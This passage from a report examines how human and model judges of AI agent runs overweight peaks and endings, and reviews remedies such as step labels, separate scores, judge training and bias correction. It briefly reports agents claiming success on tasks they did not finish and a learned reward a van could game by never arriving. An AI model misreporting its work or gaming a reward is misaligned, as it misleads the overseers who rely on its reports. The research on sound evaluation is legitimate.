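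Every run in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected every run would have had a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the workflow view made people better at telling good runs from bad ones or just more suspicious. A language model built the graphs from the agents' records, and the system might make more mistakes on new tasks because the researchers refined it on the tasks they later used in the study.

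*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar diagram for coding agents, with failed steps marked in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done or where it had gone wrong. They saw half the records as diagrams and half in the coding tool's ordinary text display. They answered 95 percent of questions correctly with the diagrams, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76 percent with the text, taking 100 seconds.

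These questions told people what to look for, and each record covered only part of a session. The test therefore shows that diagrams make information easier to find, but a judge choosing between two long runs must first realise that there is something to find. The red marks could also mislead a judge who counted them as equally serious. In one run that Yan and colleagues describe, the diagram marked three errors. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm, while the other two stopped the agent from producing the page the user wanted.

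Neither study asked people to compare runs. Diagrams probably help judges read and remember steps in the middle, but may not change how much weight judges give to what they remember. In the earlier model, a middle step had an influence of 0.30 because many judges never read it or forgot it. If judges also gave the ending double weight, the ending would have 6.7 times as much influence as that step. A display that made every judge read and remember the middle step would raise its influence to 1, but the ending would still count twice as much. To measure how much the position of an error still matters with a diagram, a researcher could show the five-district runs proposed earlier in both an ordinary display and a diagram, and compare how much moving the error changes votes in each.

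### Labelling only the key moments

Some researchers use the peak–end rule to save effort instead of trying to correct for it. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recording how excited people felt while playing a video game. Normally, players watch a recording of the whole game and rate their excitement throughout. With *PREFAB*, a model predicts when a player's feelings changed sharply, the player gives ratings only around those moments, and the method fills in the rest by interpolating smoothly between the ratings.

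In a study with 25 people, this shortcut reduced mental and physical effort and made people more confident in their ratings, without lowering the quality of the labels. It saved time only under some conditions. The shortcut makes sense for feelings, which often change gradually between events. It also suits researchers who want to predict what people will later say about an experience, if that depends largely on its peaks and ending.

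An agent's work can go wrong without any visible change. Suppose an annotator rates steps 1, 5 and 10 of a run at 3 each. Interpolation gives 3 to every step in between, including step 7, where the agent guessed a price and lowered the run's value by 5. That step should be worth −5, so the total is 8 points too high. A model used to find striking moments could easily miss such a step, or the misread hotel price in the travel-planning run described earlier.

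Labelling only key moments is therefore safer for judging events that software can detect reliably, such as deleting a file or sending an email, than for judging whether the whole run was sound. Developers can test this approach by having people check a random sample of the skipped steps. If 5 percent of skipped steps contain errors, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Developers should also add the results of these checks to the training data, because a reward model trained only on ratings of key moments has little chance to learn how to score routine work.

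### Designs compared

| Design | What it targets | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of parts, combined by a fixed formula | Extra weight on the peak, the ending or early steps; neglect of length if the formula counts it | Average ratings did not depend on order in the robot study; no test on agent runs | More ratings per run; results depend on the formula and the boundaries |
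| One opinion, updated throughout | Extra weight on early steps | Removed the order effect for frisbee players | The judge must follow the whole run |
| Choosing at every turn | Faults that readers miss afterwards | Best for one of three chatbot pairs | About nine minutes per conversation; hides where each agent's own choices lead |
| Random order of the two runs | Advantage of the run seen second | Later performers scored higher in song and skating contests | Almost none |
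| Charts on a shared time scale | Neglect of length | Removed it for records of discomfort; no sign of less peak–end weighting | Someone must first rate every step |
| Looping videos side by side | Extra weight on the peak and the ending | Bewley and Lecue did not test the effect | Impractical for long runs |
| Highlighted moments and features | Overlooked details | Repeated answers matched 89% of the time, against 79% | 39% more time; may draw attention to extremes |
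| Workflow view | Unread or forgotten steps | People noticed failure in 65% of sessions, against 30% | Little help with false facts; effect on good runs unknown |
| Diagram of a coding agent's steps | Errors that are hard to find | 95% of answers correct, against 76%, in less than half the time | Harmless errors can look serious |
| Ratings of key moments only | Annotators' workload, not a bias | Less effort with no loss of quality for players' feelings | Can miss errors that look like routine work |

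## Does changing the question, the statistical model or the judge reduce them?

Each of these changes can reduce some of the distortions, but each has limitations. Labeling individual steps and giving separate scores leave less of the weighting to the judge, but they take a lot of time. Training can make people's choices follow a formula, which helps only if the formula is right. A statistical correction requires runs whose quality the analyst already knows, and model judges also make errors. The main studies of these methods did not measure how much weight judges gave to peaks or endings, so part of the answer comes from calculation.

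### Labels on single steps

A fixed formula can combine labels on single steps as well as ratings of larger parts. Some labels will still be wrong, but the mistakes need not give the ending extra weight. If a judge mislabels 5 percent of steps at random, about three quarters of 28-step runs will contain at least one wrong label. Over many runs, these errors will be spread evenly across early and late steps, unless the judge tires and labels late steps less carefully.

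The judge also needs to know whether to use hindsight. Opening a file can be a sensible step even if the file proves useless. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), model judges looked for errors in customer-service and data-analysis runs. For each step, they saw only what had come before, so the run's result could not influence the label. But this also caused mistakes, such as flagging a reasonable intermediate step in a data-analysis run as an error. The people who checked the labels saw the whole run, which gave them more context but also exposed them to outcome bias.

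Checking took about 20 minutes for each customer-service run and 30 for each data-analysis run. The three annotators were experienced data scientists and only had to assess steps that a model had already flagged. A plain "error" label also doesn't record severity, so a formula that counts errors would weight a wasted search the same as a deleted contract.

An easier option is to keep the vote on the whole run and ask the judge which steps decided it. In the earlier example, a judge who preferred the showy run would probably name the brilliant chart and the polished report. A learner could then reward those two steps without rewarding the small mistake between them, whereas ordinary DPO reinforces all five steps equally. But this still would not teach the learner that the steady agent's work was useful, because the judge had no reason to mention it. An explanation can show which steps influenced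 the judge, but not which ones should have. People can also be wrong about their reasons. On compar:IA, visitors called the same answer less complete when it appeared all at once.

### Separate scores for success, side effects and efficiency

A single vote covers whether the agent succeeded, whether it did any harm and how much effort it wasted. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked annotators about these separately. The runs came from agents that operated websites, phones and desktop computers for up to 100 steps. Annotators first decided whether the agent had completed its task. If it had, they scored its alignment and efficiency as 0, 0.5 or 1. If it had not, they recorded the kinds of error that caused the failure.

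Alignment here means the agent's actions stayed within what the user wanted. A run scored 1 if they all did, and 0.5 if one or two minor actions went beyond the task but had no lasting effect, such as an accidental click on an advertisement. It scored 0 for lasting harm, such as deleting mail the user had only asked the agent to read. For efficiency, a run scored 1 if an expert would have taken nearly the same path, 0.5 if it contained visible waste, and 0 if it was mostly detours and repeated actions.

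These definitions address several of the distortions. Wasted effort has its own question, so judges are less likely to overlook it. The alignment score depends on whether the agent undid a side effect, not on when the side effect occurred. Annotators must also fail any run in which the agent guessed an answer instead of finding it, even if the guess was right, which limits outcome bias. The aquarium runs with a guessed ticket price would therefore have failed even if the final figure had been correct.

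This careful labelling took about 800 hours. Each of 1,128 runs went to three of the six annotators, all computer science graduate students, who read it independently. All three agreed on 75 percent of the runs, and two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282. Sun and colleagues discarded 109 runs with quality problems and kept 1,019. When reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for a set of especially hard cases, they still found 18 wrong labels. The 800 hours come to about 47 minutes for each run kept. At that rate, labelling the 4,076 runs behind DSArena's 2,038 votes would take about 3,200 hours.

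Separate scores do not remove every distortion. Annotators score efficiency after reading the whole run, so one memorable detour could decide that score, and a good ending could raise every score at once. Failed runs get no alignment or efficiency score, so an agent that makes one error at the end gets no credit for working carefully until then.

More problems appear when a developer combines the scores into the single number that most training algorithms need:

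Reward = a × success + b × alignment + c × efficiency

Suppose two agents both succeed. The first scores 0.5 for alignment and 1 for efficiency, and the second scores 1 and 0. The second gets the higher reward only if the alignment weight b is more than twice the efficiency weight c. The developer has to choose this trade-off openly, which is better than leaving it to each judge. But efficiency scores can't fall below 0, so the scale may be too coarse to separate a run with 400 wasted steps from one with 40, and duration neglect then returns. If the developer asks for an overall grade instead, judges also go back to using their own weights.

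A single grade can build in a peak rule, as it does in the written criteria that Wang and colleagues gave their model judges. On planning tasks, one or two redundant tool calls lower the grade from 5 to 4, but inventing a tool result lowers it to 1, and so does inventing twenty. For requests that the agent should refuse, judges grade the run by its worst safety outcome. This makes sense when one violation makes a run unacceptable, but an agent trained on such grades would have no incentive to avoid a second violation after the first.

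### Teaching judges to follow the formula

Developers could also keep the preference model and try to make people's choices fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game like the van game described earlier. Participants learned what each event was worth, then chose between pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to make these choices follow either partial return (the sum of the rewards) or regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour).

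In the first experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these and practised with feedback. They then judged paths in the same game or in a new one with a spaceship and different rewards.

The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret. A follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. One group chose the path they would prefer to start with. This question was meant to make them consider the change in expected return, which is the path's rewards plus any improvement in the van's prospects.

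| What changed | Target formula | People (changed group, control) | Did choices move towards the formula? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Scores on the screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Lessons, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Lessons, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
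| Lessons, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Lessons, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not reliably | Yes |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Not reliably | Yes |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | Not reliably | Mixed |

The last column shows whether a reward fitted to a group's choices led to near-perfect driving more often than one fitted to the control group's. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. The p-values also treat every choice as a separate observation, although most groups had only nine or ten people making about 50 choices each. The results may therefore be less certain than they look.

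Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. Whether this improves judgment depends on the formula. People taught about partial return followed it more closely, but the reward learned from their choices in the same game was worse than the one learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns. For example, the two paths in each pair were equally long, so adding 2 to the reward for every step would not change any comparison. But it would turn the game's penalty of 1 per move into a bonus of 1, and the van could then collect more reward by never arriving.

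Training people to judge agents could go wrong in a similar way. If a developer taught judges to add up the steps and ignore their order, the judges might stop penalising a late error that the agent had no time to repair. Their votes would then fit the standard model better but serve users worse. To find out whether training improves judgment, a developer would have to test judges on runs whose benefit to the user is known. Judging was also easier in the game than it would be with agents, because participants knew what every event was worth.

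Answers to different questions can also complement each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Judges of agent runs could say both which run left the user better off and which agent made better decisions. The labels would then record the result and the decisions separately, although outcome bias could still affect the second answer.

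### Estimating a judge's weights and removing them

An analyst could instead measure how much weight judges give to the peak and the ending, then correct for it. This requires calibration runs in which the analyst knows the value of each step. For example, researchers could plant errors in a run and measure how long a user takes to fix them. Judges then vote on pairs of these runs, and the analyst fits the following formula to their votes:

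P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁ × D_sum + b₂ × D_best + b₃ × D_last))

Each D is run A's value minus run B's, for the sum of all steps, the best step or the last step. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure how much each difference affects the judge. For a judge who only adds up the steps, b₂ and b₃ are 0.

Suppose the estimated weights are 0.1 for the sum, 0.5 for the best step and 0.5 for the last step. Compared with the steady run, the showy run has a sum that is 5 lower, a best step that is 3 higher and a last step that is 1 higher. The total is −0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the formula predicts that judges will choose the showy run 82 percent of the time. If the analyst removes the terms for the best and last steps, only −0.5 remains. The predicted share for the showy run then falls to 38 percent, so the steady run ranks higher.

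For ordinary runs, where the value of each step is unknown, the analyst would keep the estimated weights fixed and look for the step rewards that best explain the votes. The agent would then train on the unweighted sum of those rewards.

The calibration runs must vary the sum, the best step and the last step independently, because these usually rise and fall together. The known values must also include later consequences, or the correction will remove weight that the ending should have. If b₁ is 0, the votes contain no information about steps that are never the best or the last, so no correction can recover the value of a routine check among them.

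Without calibration runs, the analyst can't tell judges' biases from their values. As with the holiday customers' star ratings, the votes could look the same whether judges cared more about the final report or gave it extra weight by mistake. Collecting more votes would not help.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines the same problem for systems that learn by watching what people do. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a system could also infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and finish late. The paper cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any behaviour is consistent with any set of values if the system can assume any bias. For instance, someone who perfectly pursues a goal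 acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice for achieving it.

Shah and colleagues tested what a learner would need to know to overcome this. They simulated people moving around a grid to reach rewards, and gave some of these people biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The learner inferred what each person wanted, and the researchers calculated how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn by pursuing what the learner had inferred.

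| What the learner knew or assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The true rewards in some tasks, which it used to learn the bias | 89.5% |
| People are close to perfect, as a starting point it could revise | 86.4% |
| People usually choose better actions, with random errors | 79.7% |
| People are perfect | 67.0% |
| Nothing about rewards or biases | 2.6% |

The last learner failed even though it predicted behaviour well. When the simulated person acted perfectly, this learner correctly predicted 72 percent of moves in new grids, compared with 62 and 64 percent for the two most successful learners. A model can therefore predict what people do, or how they vote, and still be badly wrong about what they want.

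Calibration runs would play the same role as the tasks with known rewards, but the learner needed many of those tasks. It was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. It also relied on people having the same bias in similar tasks, and a judge's weights for short coding runs may not apply to long research runs. The experiment used simulated behaviour rather than human votes, so its percentages don't show how well a correction for peak–end judgments would work.

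### Model judges as substitutes

On DSArena, model judges matched users' votes only about two thirds of the time and favoured signs of work, even though they don't get bored and can have the whole run in their input rather than relying on memory as people do. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare model judges with more carefully checked labels.

Wang and colleagues designed their 1,171 pairs so that a judge could not succeed just by choosing the longer or neater run. In most categories, the better and worse runs had almost the same average length. They made some of the worse runs by adding one flaw to the text of a good run, without changing its tool calls. Judges that compared two runs saw each pair in both orders. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the better run 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

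Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Probably few pairs of runs were that long, since the longest single run had only about 30,000 tokens. The accuracy of general language models rose from 60 percent on runs of up to five turns to 72 percent on runs of 16 to 20 turns, and was 66 percent on runs of more than 30. Reward models that scored each run separately were right only 52 percent of the time on those longest runs. The mix of tasks also changed with length, so length alone may not explain these differences.

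Even a judge with these limits can be useful. When Qwen-Plus picked the best of four attempts at each task in another benchmark, the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1. A perfect judge would have raised it to 61.5.

Evidence on whether model judges give more weight to the start or the end of a run is indirect and mixed. Wang and colleagues report that judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long run if the agent had been helpful until then. *OSReward* suggests that judges rely too much on the ending. In two thirds of wrong verdicts across 27 models, the judge accepted a task that the agent had not finished, and many of these runs ended with the agent claiming success.

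In *OSReward*, removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 23 percent of the verdicts, while varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Judges evidently relied heavily on the agent's own account. But *OSReward* removed the text from every step, so the result can't show whether the closing claim mattered more than the rest. Giving model judges the five-district runs proposed earlier could test this directly.

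The best judge in *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 90 percent of all runs correctly but only 70 percent of the 284 hardest. Answering "fail" every time would have done equally well on the hard set. Newer models may do better. The models were also poor at giving the separate scores. Their best results were 71 for efficiency and 59 for alignment, on a scale where giving every run the same grade earns 50. So these models could not replace the people who scored the runs by hand.

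A model judge can also be right for the wrong reason. In *Counsel*, annotators checked 1,131 criticisms that three model judges made of individual steps.

| Model judge | Steps flagged | Right step | Right step and sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |

These percentages come from the published counts. The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for the best judge (88 and 65 percent). Qwen3 was right slightly more often than GPT-OSS-120B with high effort, but it found only 148 well-explained errors, compared with 250. Pisupati and colleagues did not look for errors that the judges had missed, so a judge could do well in this table while overlooking most of the errors.

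Using several model judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of three top judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

### How a model judge inherits human weighting

A model judge trained on human votes, like any reward model fitted to them, can learn to give peaks and endings the same extra weight that people do. Testing it on new votes from the same people would not reveal this bias, because those votes share it. The judge can even exaggerate the bias. If people choose the showy run 88 percent of the time, a judge that always gives the most likely verdict will choose it every time.

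Sun and colleagues show that training can reduce judges' known bias toward accepting failed runs. They trained small judges on about 97,000 samples labeled by agreement among stronger models, then gave them extra training on failed runs that looked successful. The smaller judge then caught 86 percent of failed runs, up from 60 percent, but the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 99 to 87 percent. It still graded alignment poorly, as did the stronger models.

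The researchers could correct the tendency to accept failed runs because they knew about it and could measure it against carefully checked human labels. To correct extra weight on the ending in the same way, a developer would need runs whose right verdict is known from something other than ordinary votes.
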